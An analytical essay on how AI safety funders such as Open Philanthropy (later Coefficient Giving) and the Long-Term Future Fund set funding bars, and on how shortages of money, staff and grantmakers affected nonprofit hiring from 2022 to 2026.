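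The pause did not affect existing commitments. Open Philanthropy kept paying for whatever its core grantees needed to avoid costly disruption, and it still made some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear any new bar. Its calls for applications stayed open, but staff stopped evaluating most submissions. It expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month and then to fund them within three months.

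Open Philanthropy lifted the pause around the end of December, after less than two months. That was a short delay compared with an ordinary grant investigation, but Open Philanthropy had also said that the new bar might reduce support for many projects or for relatively few. A director waiting for a decision that winter couldn't tell whether to expect a late grant, a smaller grant or no grant, so the safest response was to advertise no jobs until the decision came.

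### Working backward from a spending rate

Ideally, a funder would estimate how much good each current and future proposal would do per dollar, then fund everything better than the weakest grant it will ever make. Open Philanthropy had tried versions of this but didn't trust the results enough to act on them. In *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (January 2023), Holden Karnofsky, one of the organization's two chief executives, described the simpler method that replaced the pause.

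Staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. If they could make only one of two grants, the one they would choose ranked higher. Each team leader ranked the team's own grants, using rough estimates of impact and a lot of intuition. Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders, and staff divided the result into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. They could then see which grants they would have funded with any given budget.

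They then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend, using as a guide the yearly spending that would exhaust its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. They assumed longtermist work would receive 30 to 50 percent of all the money available to Open Philanthropy, a cautious range but no lower than the roughly 30 percent such work had received so far.

If investments earn a return of r a year after inflation, a funder exhausts its capital in n years by spending this fraction of the original amount every year:

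r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With a 5 percent return, the formula gives annual spending of about 8 percent of capital for 20 years or 5.5 percent for 50 years. That is $80 million or $55 million a year for every $1 billion. If the funder spends slightly less than 5 percent a year, the money never runs out. The 20-year horizon allows about 45 percent more spending each year than the 50-year one, which could easily decide whether a group near the bar gets a grant, though Open Philanthropy didn't consider the difference between the two rates huge.

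Open Philanthropy set its bar so that its spending could roughly double before putting it on course to exhaust its capital in 20 years. This implies it was spending about 4 percent of the capital a year, a rate it could have sustained forever at a 5 percent return. It left this room because it expected the supply of good proposals to grow faster than its capital over the next few years. Much of the room had probably gone by March 2025. Berger (2025) wrote that month, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, that Good Ventures was approaching the spending level at which its founders would give away their fortune within their lifetimes.

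Some readers thought the plan was too slow for a funder that took seriously the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. One suggested spending the AI money in five to ten years. By the same formula, a ten-year horizon allows spending about 13 percent a year, more than three times the implied rate. At that rate, the bar would have been lower and many more people could have had jobs in 2023, but less money would have been left for later.

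Open Philanthropy replied that it might want extra capital for a "crunch time" when transformative AI was close and it was clearer what needed doing. It added that even a 10 to 25 percent chance of slower progress would be some reason to hold money back. It had also reviewed the next-best grants in its ranking and didn't think they were good enough to justify spending faster. This last reason matters most for jobs in 2023, because it concerns the projects that a lower bar would have funded. Outsiders couldn't check it without seeing the ranking, which they couldn't do.

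A reader of the November announcement also argued for spending more. If a funder expects its bar to fall again soon, the reader reasoned, it should lower the bar now, because the grants it rejects today are better than some it will make later. This is a good argument when a shortage is temporary. But Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and Berger wrote that the Future Fund's collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Such a lasting loss justified a higher bar, even by the reader's reasoning.

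### How much past funding would have passed

Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. It would fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, such as when they took little staff time to investigate. It was reluctant to let tier 5 grantees expect long-term support, because it might raise the bar again.

| Place in the ranking | Share of past dollars | Approximate amount | New guidance |
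|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 or better | 40% | $94M | Fund |
| Tier 5 | 30% | $70M | Fund under some conditions |
| Below tier 5 | 30% | $70M | Do not fund |

The percentages come from Open Philanthropy. The dollar amounts are those percentages of an unofficial total from a reader, who counted 142 longtermist grants worth about $235 million in Open Philanthropy's public records from July 2021 onward.

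The share of past grantmaking that would have passed therefore depends on tier 5. It would have been 40 percent if Open Philanthropy had funded none of those grants and 70 percent if it had funded all of them. Its point estimate was the midpoint, 55 percent, which means about 45 percent of its recent longtermist spending, or roughly $106 million, would have failed the new test. Karnofsky stressed that this did not make those grants bad.

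These are shares of dollars, and the share of grantees or jobs could be quite different. In the reader's count, the ten largest grants totaled $129 million, more than half of the total. Reclassifying one or two of them as above or below the bar would change the percentage a lot, even if the other 130 or so grants stayed as they were. The figures also exclude grants by FTX-linked funders, so they don't show how many of the Future Fund's grantees would have cleared the bar.

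Even so, Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist funding to be flat or up in the coming years. The 55 percent estimate applies a new standard to old grants and doesn't forecast spending. Stronger proposals from groups that had lost other support would replace those that fell below the bar. First-year funding was near the low end of what Open Philanthropy expected. In March 2024 Berger reported that grantmaking on catastrophic risks hadn't increased much yet, and that the growth in 2023 had mostly been in Open Philanthropy's own staff.

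Berger also argued that a change in the bar affects some fields more than others. Many global health projects do similar amounts of good per dollar, so they cluster near the bar, and even a slight rise excludes a lot of them. More projects on catastrophic risks are far above or far below the bar, so a slight rise should exclude fewer.

The tier exercise seems hard to reconcile with this, since 45 percent of the longtermist dollars fell below the new bar. The most likely explanation is that the bar rose more than slightly. Karnofsky described the new bar as much higher, but when a reader asked whether it had doubled or tripled, Open Philanthropy had no good answer because its staff had ranked the grants without measuring how much better one was than the next.

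### The Long-Term Future Fund's numerical bar

At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one manager scores each application from −5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. The fund approves the application if the average is above a threshold. In August 2023, *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* used recent applications to estimate what different thresholds would cost over six months, and gave fictional but representative examples.

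| Threshold | When it applied | Six-month cost | Example of a grant that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Before November 2022 | $7.5M | $85,000 for a computer science graduate to try a different research area after little success in the last one |
| 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 | $5M | $75,000 for nine months of research by a recent master's graduate |
| 2.9 | August 2023 | Between $1M and $5M | $7,500 for a physics doctoral student to spend four months moving into AI safety |

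The fund had never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months while its threshold was 2.0. Returning to that threshold in 2023 would have cost more than before because the fund was receiving more and better applications. It received an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022, and 90 in early 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). A funder with a fixed budget has to keep raising its bar when the field grows this fast.

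Bergal and colleagues estimated that the bar the fund adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28 percent of its earlier 2022 grants, assuming its managers had scored applications consistently. This figure is not comparable to Open Philanthropy's 45 percent, because the fund appears to have counted grants, while Open Philanthropy counted dollars. The 28 percent also covers only the bar's rise from 2.0 to 2.5, not its later rise to 2.9.

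The fund first raised its bar because the field as a whole had less money, and raised it again because the fund itself was running out of cash. In the spring of 2023 it was spending about $1 million a month, and on July 3 it had $992,870 in reserve. It put on hold about 40 percent of the grants that had cleared its bar, starting with the lowest-ranked.

Some applicants didn't know about the hold. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one person who had applied at the end of April reported hearing nothing for about four months, despite sending two emails. The fund apologized for the delay and for missing the emails. It is unclear whether the application was on hold or stuck in a backlog.

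Open Philanthropy's decisions added to the uncertainty. It had supplied about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022. In 2023 it replaced its guaranteed support with a temporary match, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Both sides wanted the fund to be more independent. Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, calculated that the fund needed $6.2 million for the next six months. It expected about $700,000 from donors, which the match would turn into $2.1 million, leaving it $4.1 million short.

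The public appeal brought in about $1.1 million by mid-September, or $3.3 million with the match. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bar peaked around then and had returned to its early 2023 level by the spring of 2024. Over the 11 months the paper covers, the fund accepted 19.3 percent of applications, down from 37.4 percent over the previous 16 months. The acceptance rate also fell by about half among applications that got past the first screening, from 50.0 to 23.7 percent, so an increase in irrelevant applications can't explain the drop.

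The fund's bar moved so often partly because the fund generally doesn't save money from one year to the next. It lowers the bar when donations are high and raises it when they are low, whereas Open Philanthropy plans over decades. Someone who applied in August 2023 therefore faced a higher bar than an equally good applicant in January. The fund worked this way because it can't invest its cash as boldly as a large foundation can, and because donors had complained in the past about funds that were slow to give money away. The fund is now closing. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* (2026) cites its managers' other work and the legal complexity of unusual grants, and doesn't mention a shortage of money.

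### Renewals, new groups and newcomers

After raising its bar, Open Philanthropy expected to discontinue more grants than usual, though it generally tried to give organizations time to plan around the change. Existing grantees probably had an advantage over new groups in tier 5, because Open Philanthropy was more willing to fund a tier 5 grant that took little time to investigate, and its staff can usually assess a group they already know more quickly.

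New groups were more exposed, and some may never have started. In 2022, a team at Rethink Priorities focused on helping create longtermist "megaprojects", which were meant to use very large amounts of money and employ many people. It dropped that focus for 2023 because of the changes in funding after FTX collapsed. Nobody can count the jobs such projects would have offered.

Rethink Priorities kept growing, but more slowly. It hired 32 people in 2022 and expected to end that year with 58 permanent staff (Rethink Priorities, 2022). In 2023 it hired 14 and expected to reach 72, while its spending rose from about $7.5 million to $11.4 million (Rethink Priorities, 2023). A higher bar for longtermist grants can explain only part of the slowdown, because AI took up only 23 percent of the organization's resources in 2023 and much of the rest went to animal welfare and global health.

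Among individual applicants, newcomers to the field were especially likely to fall just below the new bar. The Long-Term Future Fund described a common type of borderline application, in which a student or recent graduate of a leading university wants to spend 6 to 12 months on a research project that their mentor likes but the fund's managers aren't excited about. The typical application of this kind would have narrowly passed before November 2022 and narrowly failed afterward. Some of these people would probably have applied for jobs at AI safety nonprofits a year or two later, so the higher bar may also have reduced the number of candidates.

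Open Philanthropy still encouraged people to apply if they were in doubt, because strong applicants sometimes underestimated their chances. This was reasonable advice, since an application takes some days of work and a grant can fund a year or more. But a group shouldn't advertise a job when it has only applied for the money.

### Whether employers can plan around an unpublished bar

Open Philanthropy did not publish its longtermist bar. It defined the bar by pointing its staff to specific past grants, and outsiders didn't know which grants those were. It apparently didn't tell grantees their own tiers either.

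A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, objected that this secrecy discouraged new organizations. The commenter's team was more hesitant to start groups that would need longtermist funding from Open Philanthropy than groups that would seek funding from GiveWell, which explains its standards in detail. Potential founders had the same worry.

Publishing the full list of tiers would have caused other problems. Many readers would have taken a tier as a grade for the whole organization, but it applied to one grant, and a single request can include activities in several tiers. Staff had also made the list quickly to find a cutoff, so its finer distinctions probably meant little. People at Rethink Priorities and Lightcone were happy for their tiers to be public, however low. Someone at another grantee, the Atlas Fellowship, offered the same but then withdrew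 the offer because they expected readers to misinterpret the numbers.

Knowing the bar would also have helped employers less than the objection suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund published its threshold in August 2023, after raising it twice in less than a year, and applicants could not know what score they would get. In global health, Open Philanthropy does publish a numerical bar, which requires each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It roughly doubled that bar after its assets fell, so grantees who knew the number still faced a sudden change.

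A funder can also withdraw for reasons that have little to do with the bar. When Good Ventures stopped funding a few areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, an Open Philanthropy staff member apologized to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise".

For an employer, the length of a commitment matters more than exactly where the bar sits. Because Open Philanthropy honored its commitments during the pause, a group with 18 months left on a grant could keep paying its staff and wouldn't face the new bar until renewal. More recently, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work offered grants that were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years. A group that relies on such a grant must clear the bar again every year or two, and it can plan its hiring around those dates.

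The objection is therefore strongest for founders, who have no funding commitment yet, and for groups whose grants are about to end. Open Philanthropy could easily have helped those groups by privately telling each grantee its tier, as several readers suggested. Tier 5 grantees had the most to gain, since Open Philanthropy already doubted that it would keep funding them. With a few months' warning, their directors could have approached other funders or left a vacancy unfilled.

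The Long-Term Future Fund has published fictionalized versions of grants it narrowly accepted or rejected, most recently in *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024). This is a reasonable compromise because founders can compare their plans with the examples, and the fund doesn't have to rank real organizations in public.

The bar still matters in 2026, even though Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown several times over. In September, Coefficient Giving said it would keep turning down many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. Its faster approvals especially help grants clearly above the bar, but a strong group's next few positions may still not qualify. A grantmaker explained in Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a group may be performing well and able to do some good with more money, but not enough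 good per dollar to clear the bar.

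## Shortage of money, shortage of people, shortage of grantmakers

Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding in late 2022 because it expected more good proposals than it could afford. In May 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was advertising for grantmakers because it had more money than its staff could give away. Meanwhile, some AI safety nonprofits had the money for new jobs but couldn't find people to fill them.

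One way to tell these shortages apart is to ask which addition would produce the most new work at an organization: a million dollars, a qualified applicant, or a grantmaker (here, a person who finds and vets grants). The organization is short of whichever one would.

If a group has several good candidates but no money to pay them, $1 million would employ five of them for a year at an all-in cost of $200,000 each, while another applicant would make no difference. Another group might have money for four researchers and plenty of junior candidates, but nobody to supervise them. More money would not help that group, but hiring a senior researcher who can supervise three juniors would let it fill all four posts. If a funder has plenty of money but many unread proposals, a grantmaker who moves $30 million could fund 150 jobs for a year at the same cost per job.

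The test should include only work that would not have happened otherwise. If a colleague would have approved the same $30 million a month later, the new grantmaker has mostly saved those 150 people a month of waiting. Results also vary between parts of a field, and in 2023 AI safety was short of money, people and grantmakers at once.

### Too little money in 2023

John Wentworth's short post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023) made the shortage of money widely known. For years, grantmakers had told Wentworth, a researcher living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, that they had money left over after funding everything they found promising. This had reversed in the previous month or two. Wentworth had heard that the fund was short of cash and that a new program, Lightspeed Grants, had received far more promising applications than it could fund. The evidence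 was mostly word of mouth, and Wentworth didn't know whether the change would last.

Figures from Lightspeed Grants, a program run by Lightcone Infrastructure partly with Jaan Tallinn's money, soon supported the claim. In a comment on *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, posted that August, one of its evaluators reported about 600 requests totaling around $150 million. The evaluator thought $15 million to $20 million of this was worth funding by the standards of earlier rounds elsewhere, but expected to give out $5 million to $10 million, leaving a shortfall of $5 million to $15 million.

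The number of applications made the shortage of money look much worse than it was. The evaluator's standards would have ruled out 87 to 90 percent of the money requested, even if Lightspeed had had plenty to give. The evaluator also guessed that, with more time, they would have found another $5 million to $10 million of equally good proposals. Lightspeed was therefore also short of grantmaker time, but a second evaluator would have been little use without more money to give.

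Employers felt the shortage too. In the comments on Wentworth's post, someone from FAR.AI wrote that the group could definitely use more funding. But it would still rather hire a person who met its standard than have that person take a well-paid job elsewhere and donate, though the two options were getting closer in value. By this test, which is nearly the same as the one above, FAR.AI needed people slightly more than money, even in a lean year. It was also moving idle cash out of accounts that paid no interest. At the 5 percent then available, a group with $4 million in the bank could pay for one job with the interest.

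Outsiders could easily miss all this. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* was written by someone who had spent about six months asking whether the field needed researchers or donations more, and nobody had mentioned a serious shortage of money. They started a project before its grant was approved, and the grant fell through. They asked funders to publish, every few months, how much applicants had requested, how much the funder expected to give, and how much it would give if it had more money. This would take a funder very little time and would help anyone deciding whether to leave a job.

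In the same months, Open Philanthropy's AI teams were short of staff rather than money, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023). Only one of its grantmakers, Ajeya Cotra, worked mainly on technical AI safety, and its wider team on catastrophic risks was hiring for 16 roles. One reader of Wentworth's post doubted this explanation because a funder that raises its bar for grants is acting as if money is the limit. But Open Philanthropy could have been short of both. The new bar had left room for spending to double, yet a year later grantmaking on catastrophic risks had barely grown, which is what a shortage of staff would produce.

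A shortage of grantmakers at a large funder can also leave small applicants short of money. By another reader's count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging about $38,000. If a small grant takes nearly as much staff time as a large one, a funder with few staff will prefer large grants to organizations it already knows. Individuals and new groups then have to apply to smaller funders, which had much less to give. Open Philanthropy could have passed more money to those funders, but it was trying to make the Long-Term Future Fund less dependent on its funding.

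Wentworth's description was accurate in 2023 but is a poor fit for 2026, at least for organizations that Coefficient Giving is willing to fund. The post's suggestion that applicants might improve their chances by asking for less money is also dated, since Coefficient Giving now encourages its best grantees to ask for more.

### The argument that grantmakers are the limit

Luke Muehlhauser, one of the two grantmakers who recommended Epoch AI's renewal, argued the opposite in a May 2026 post recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams. His argument has three premises.

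The first is that donors have money they want to give. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Many of them had not yet given that money to anyone, but the argument holds even if they give only part of it. Coefficient Giving alone expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026.

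The second premise is that funders can't move money until someone has investigated where it should go, and that each investigator moves a lot of it. Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The estimate is high but believable. Hazell (2026) guessed after 20 minutes' work, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. If together they move $1 billion a year, each moves about $17 million to $33 million on average.

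The best evidence for this premise comes from Jake Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). Mendel's team, which funds technical AI safety research, tripled its staff in a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the team thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before. If the new grantmakers had only divided up the same good proposals, the total would not have grown so much. However, the team was judging its own grants. Coefficient Giving's total spending on AI was also growing, so a bigger budget may have caused some of the hiring, instead of the other way around.

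Muehlhauser's third premise is that nobody else would fill the post. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient Giving often hires one fewer person, and it routinely finishes hiring rounds with fewer people than it planned. When Mendel received an offer in 2024, no other candidate was left. If all three premises hold, failing to hire one grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

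Grant applicants also noticed the shortage. Hazell, who worked on Muehlhauser's team until early 2026, regularly saw proposals plausibly above the funding bar rejected or left in a queue because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient Giving then closed its call for AI governance proposals, partly so staff could spend more time creating new organizations. A small policy group that had planned to apply that year lost its chance, even though the funder had more money than ever.

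### Five groups that could use $10 million

The most popular reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He named five organizations that could each put an extra $10 million to good use: METR; Palisade and Apollo, which study dangerous behavior in AI models; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. If he was right, Coefficient Giving could give away $50 million without hiring anyone.

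Alexander offered the list as a quick proof of concept. $10 million is a lot for groups of this size, and METR spent less than that in all of 2024. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Still, it was fair to ask why well-known groups would lack money when their main funder has plenty. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons.

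| Why a good group may still lack money | What would close the gap |
|---|---|
| It wants money from other funders, who have less to give than Coefficient Giving | Money from other donors |
| Its extra work would do some good, but not enough per dollar to clear the bar | A lower bar, or a donor with different priorities |
| It became able to use more money soon after its last grant, and staff can't recheck every group every few months | More grantmaker time |
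| It is in the queue for a renewal or expansion, and nobody is free to investigate | More grantmaker time |

The third reason is that what funders call room for more funding, the extra money an organization could spend well within a given period, can change quickly. A group that finds a good research lead in March may have a use for $2 million that it didn't have when its grant was approved in January. A funder that reviews the group every two years won't find out until the next review unless the group tells it, and even then someone has to check the claim.

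Only half of the table supports the claim that grantmakers are the limiting factor. A group that wants more independence from Coefficient Giving would gain nothing if Coefficient Giving hired ten more people, but could hire five people itself with $1 million from another funder. Muehlhauser also mentioned the less serious possibility that some of these groups had just been approved for a very large grant and the news hadn't spread yet.

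Alexander's second question was about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings in community members as temporary evaluators. They investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. Alexander reasoned that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser replied that the two funders do different work. Nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants respond to applications. Muehlhauser's team at Coefficient Giving would probably spend most of its new staff time deciding what the field lacks, designing an organization to provide it, and recruiting a founder. This work, which grantmakers call active grantmaking, takes much more staff time per dollar. Muehlhauser also knew of private information that counted against some of the other fund's grantees, and wondered whether evaluators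 with more time would have chosen the same ones.

This is a good answer for organizations that don't exist yet, but a less convincing one for those already in the queue. Temporary evaluators could probably handle many renewals and modest expansions, where the funder knows the group well and a mistake would be easy to correct. One commenter noted that funders in other fields routinely use part-time outside reviewers, and another asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly. Hazell answered that AI safety funders were already investigating less thoroughly than they had a year earlier. If quicker checks work, the shortage of grantmakers should ease without much hiring.

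### Whether more grantmakers create more work

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. Roughly 1,400 people work full time on AI safety and there are 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organization has ten staff, each grantmaker has about three organizations to look after. Many of the 1,400 also work at companies or in government and need no grants.

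A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it would be more useful to know how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. That is the right number for the test, since it concerns new work, but nobody knows what it is. Abramovitch then made the stronger point that if grantmakers can't find enough good projects, perhaps some of them should leave and run projects themselves.

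The disagreement is about how well active grantmaking works. Aaron Scher, who joined the discussion in July, argued that a funder with plenty of money and few strong applicants doesn't obviously need more grantmakers. It needs them only if they can reliably get new projects started, and Scher hadn't seen enough evidence that they can.

The public evidence is thin. Mendel describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing, was encouraged to think bigger, and ended up with $1 million and a startup. The founders doubt they would have aimed so high without that encouragement. But a grantmaker chose this example, and estimating a success rate would require knowing about the failures too. Hazell admits that many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to publish.

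Active grantmaking also needs founders. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders are scarce too, but argued that grantmakers can find more by searching longer. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving was publicly seeking founders through *Project Tailwind*, which invites people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that "no one owns". An extra grantmaker will add less the more such searches depend on a few unusually capable people.

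Funders also compete with their own grantees for staff. Mendel's team looks for people who could succeed as researchers and already know the field well, and most of them don't want to leave research. When one becomes a grantmaker, a nonprofit loses a possible research lead. This is probably still a good trade if the new grantmaker gets dozens of people hired who would otherwise have done something else, but a poor one if most of the $30 million would have reached the same groups a few months later.

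### Long odds for applicants and empty posts for employers

Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its May 2026 hiring round because it had too few applications. While the round was still open, an anonymous commenter called Muehlhauser's post insulting to people who had applied. The commenter complained that employers keep announcing a desperate need for people and urging anyone in doubt to apply, then reject nearly everyone. In June, another commenter posted what they said was the rejection email from that round, which put the number of applications at over 1,500.

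Both sides can be right about the same hiring round. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and only one meets the employer's standard. To an average applicant, with a 1 in 300 chance, the field seems to have far too many people. But the employer has only one candidate, and the post stays empty if that person takes another offer. Another 100 similar applications probably wouldn't help.

Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving won't hire below its bar, partly because managers' time is scarce. Critics replied that if each grantmaker moves $30 million, a funder should accept weaker candidates or hire more managers. A hire who moved only a third as much would still fund about 50 jobs, which seems worth some of a manager's time. The best reply is that a poor grantmaker may also fund bad projects, which can do more harm than leaving the post empty. Mendel expected the bar to be slightly lower in the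 late 2025 round, but feared that lowering it a lot would do lasting harm, and conceded that the funder might have the balance wrong.

Applicants also had trouble finding out how much experience they needed. Alexander had understood from an earlier exchange with Hazell that grantmakers needed six or more years of work experience, but both Hazell and Muehlhauser rejected this. Muehlhauser named four people who had joined the team straight from university or graduate school and soon directed a lot of money. A later commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. A team can take on only so many beginners before it needs another experienced manager, so a recent graduate's chances depend partly on whether the funder has hired someone senior.

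The same limit affects research groups. At the end of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Even groups with funding therefore choose people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from people who have worked with the candidate. A good application may not be enough for a capable person without those connections.

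AI tools may be making this worse. The interviewees found that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding agents than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

Yet training programs are producing more junior researchers than ever. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a May 2026 evidence review, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year, even though many of these programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Some fellows will go to AI companies, universities or governments, and others already have jobs. The rest are looking for work at nonprofits that mostly want more experienced people.

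Job advertisements show the same imbalance. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on June 17. Only about four of them (6 percent) were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had explicitly senior titles such as director or chief of staff. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. The sample is small, covering eight organizations on one day, and most of the remaining titles didn't indicate seniority. But the data came from employers' hiring systems, so it doesn't depend on what managers say in interviews.

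Employers mostly agree about which posts are hardest to fill. The 38 leaders of AI safety organizations surveyed in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) had the most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds research managers and senior operations staff to the list. It also finds that many job ads for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

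Some of these requirements rule out most applicants regardless of ability. A policy job may require living in Washington or Brussels, holding a particular citizenship, or having a law degree. Other requirements combine ordinary skills. Many people have run an office or a finance team, and many understand AI risk, but few fit both descriptions. 80,000 Hours reported that several of the leaders said an introductory course or fellowship could teach someone with one to three years of relevant experience enough about AI to be hired outside technical research.

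Pay explains part of the shortage too. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes employers with fewer than 50 staff that can't match the salaries of large technology companies but want people who can lead work from the first day. These employers would call this a shortage of people, but a larger salary budget would probably let them fill some of the posts. BlueDot also recommends its own course as the way into the field, so it benefits from the idea that lack of knowledge about the field is the main obstacle. More money is least likely to help where an employer needs a skill that hardly anyone has.

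An unfilled senior post can also block other hiring. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the example of a head of operations, who sets up the recruitment, payroll and management systems that a larger staff needs. Without one, a group may be unable to hire several researchers it has the money to pay. A junior researcher whom the group rejects might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it has no funding.

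## How fast organizations can grow: the expansion of 2024 to 2026

An unfilled senior post limits how much money a group can use well. That limit, the group's room for more funding, often differs from the amount it requests. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) asked donors for $3 million but said it could productively use another $10 million.

A group may ask for less than it could use because it doesn't expect anyone to give more, or for more because it expects funders to cut the request. Its own estimate of how much it could use is also biased, since almost any organization can think of something to do with extra money. Rethink Priorities planned a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and believed it could use at least $9.3 million. A funder would want to know what the extra $1.8 million would buy and whether the group could find the people to do the work within the year.

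Epoch AI's January estimate was soon out of date. Nine months after its appeal, it received the first $22.7 million of its three-year grant, more than four times what it had spent in 2025. Epoch AI had probably based the estimate on a more modest plan than the one Coefficient Giving later funded.

### The growth in Coefficient Giving's budget

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The August figure probably excludes its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, because Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to early July.

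Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its funding for technical AI safety research rose in 2025 from $46 million to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants. Jake Mendel's account of the team that made these grants gave slightly lower figures for both years. If the letter's totals cover the same kinds of grants as the larger series, the team supplied about 60 percent of that year's increase.

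Nonprofit directors could hardly have predicted how much Coefficient Giving's expected funding would rise during 2026. In the same letter, published in March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because some teams would spend their time creating new organizations. A director who relied on this warning would have planned for a fairly flat year. That spring, Coefficient Giving said in a job advertisement that it expected to give around $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined. By September it expected to give more than that to its AI work alone, and it had already committed over $150 million to biosecurity.

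Growth in commitments also overstates growth in the money for jobs, because some grants now cover more years. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025, apparently for about a year. The new $68 million grant is eight times as large but covers three years, so the yearly amount rose by a factor of only 2.7. If a funder replaced all its one-year grants with three-year grants of the same yearly size, its commitments would triple in the first year, but its grantees would have no more to spend each year.

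### Faster approvals and Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving could commit this much partly because it had changed how it approves grants. Its technical AI safety team tried a new approval process in 2025 for an open call for proposals. In the spring of 2026, two staff members, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate, led a project to speed up grantmaking more widely. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant investigator. Investigations are also shorter, so each grantmaker can handle more of them. More than half of the grants above $20 million that its catastrophic risk teams have ever made date from 2026.

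Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the time from first conversation to confirmation at six weeks. Complex grants have usually taken four to six months to investigate. A faster decision lets a group advertise jobs sooner, but recruiting still takes months. Having fewer approvers also makes mistakes easier to miss, though the new rule describes a typical grant, and the largest ones may still need more signatures.

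Coefficient Giving also wants more organizations to fund. Through Project Tailwind, which it launched in September 2026, it is recruiting talent scouts, offering a bounty for successful founder referrals, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organizations. Emily Oehlsen, its president, thinks many people could do more good by starting their own projects, especially people now working at leading AI companies.

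New organizations usually take years to create many jobs. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. Its first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. By early 2026, it ran several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows and employed a few dozen people full time. In his letter, Berger, whose wife works at MATS, uses it as an example of how early grants compound. He argues that creating new grantees takes far more staff time per dollar at first but can bring larger benefits later.

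Berger picked MATS as a success in hindsight, and it took more than six years to reach that size. A founder who starts through Tailwind has much more money available and could build an organization faster. But most of the jobs from a project that began in late 2026 will probably not appear before 2027, unless the founder brings an existing team.

### The large grants as hiring cases

Coefficient Giving's September post highlighted four large grants. The table adds Kairos, which has published unusually clear staff numbers.

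| Organization | Commitment | Staff before | Staff since, or planned | Advertised roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | New in June 2026 | Approaching 30 in August 2026 | Research, engineering and operations; no count |
| Redwood Research | Over $70M for two years | No figure | No figure | 5 in late November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | $68M for three years | 23 in April 2026 | Plans to roughly triple its capacity | 4 in early December 2026 |
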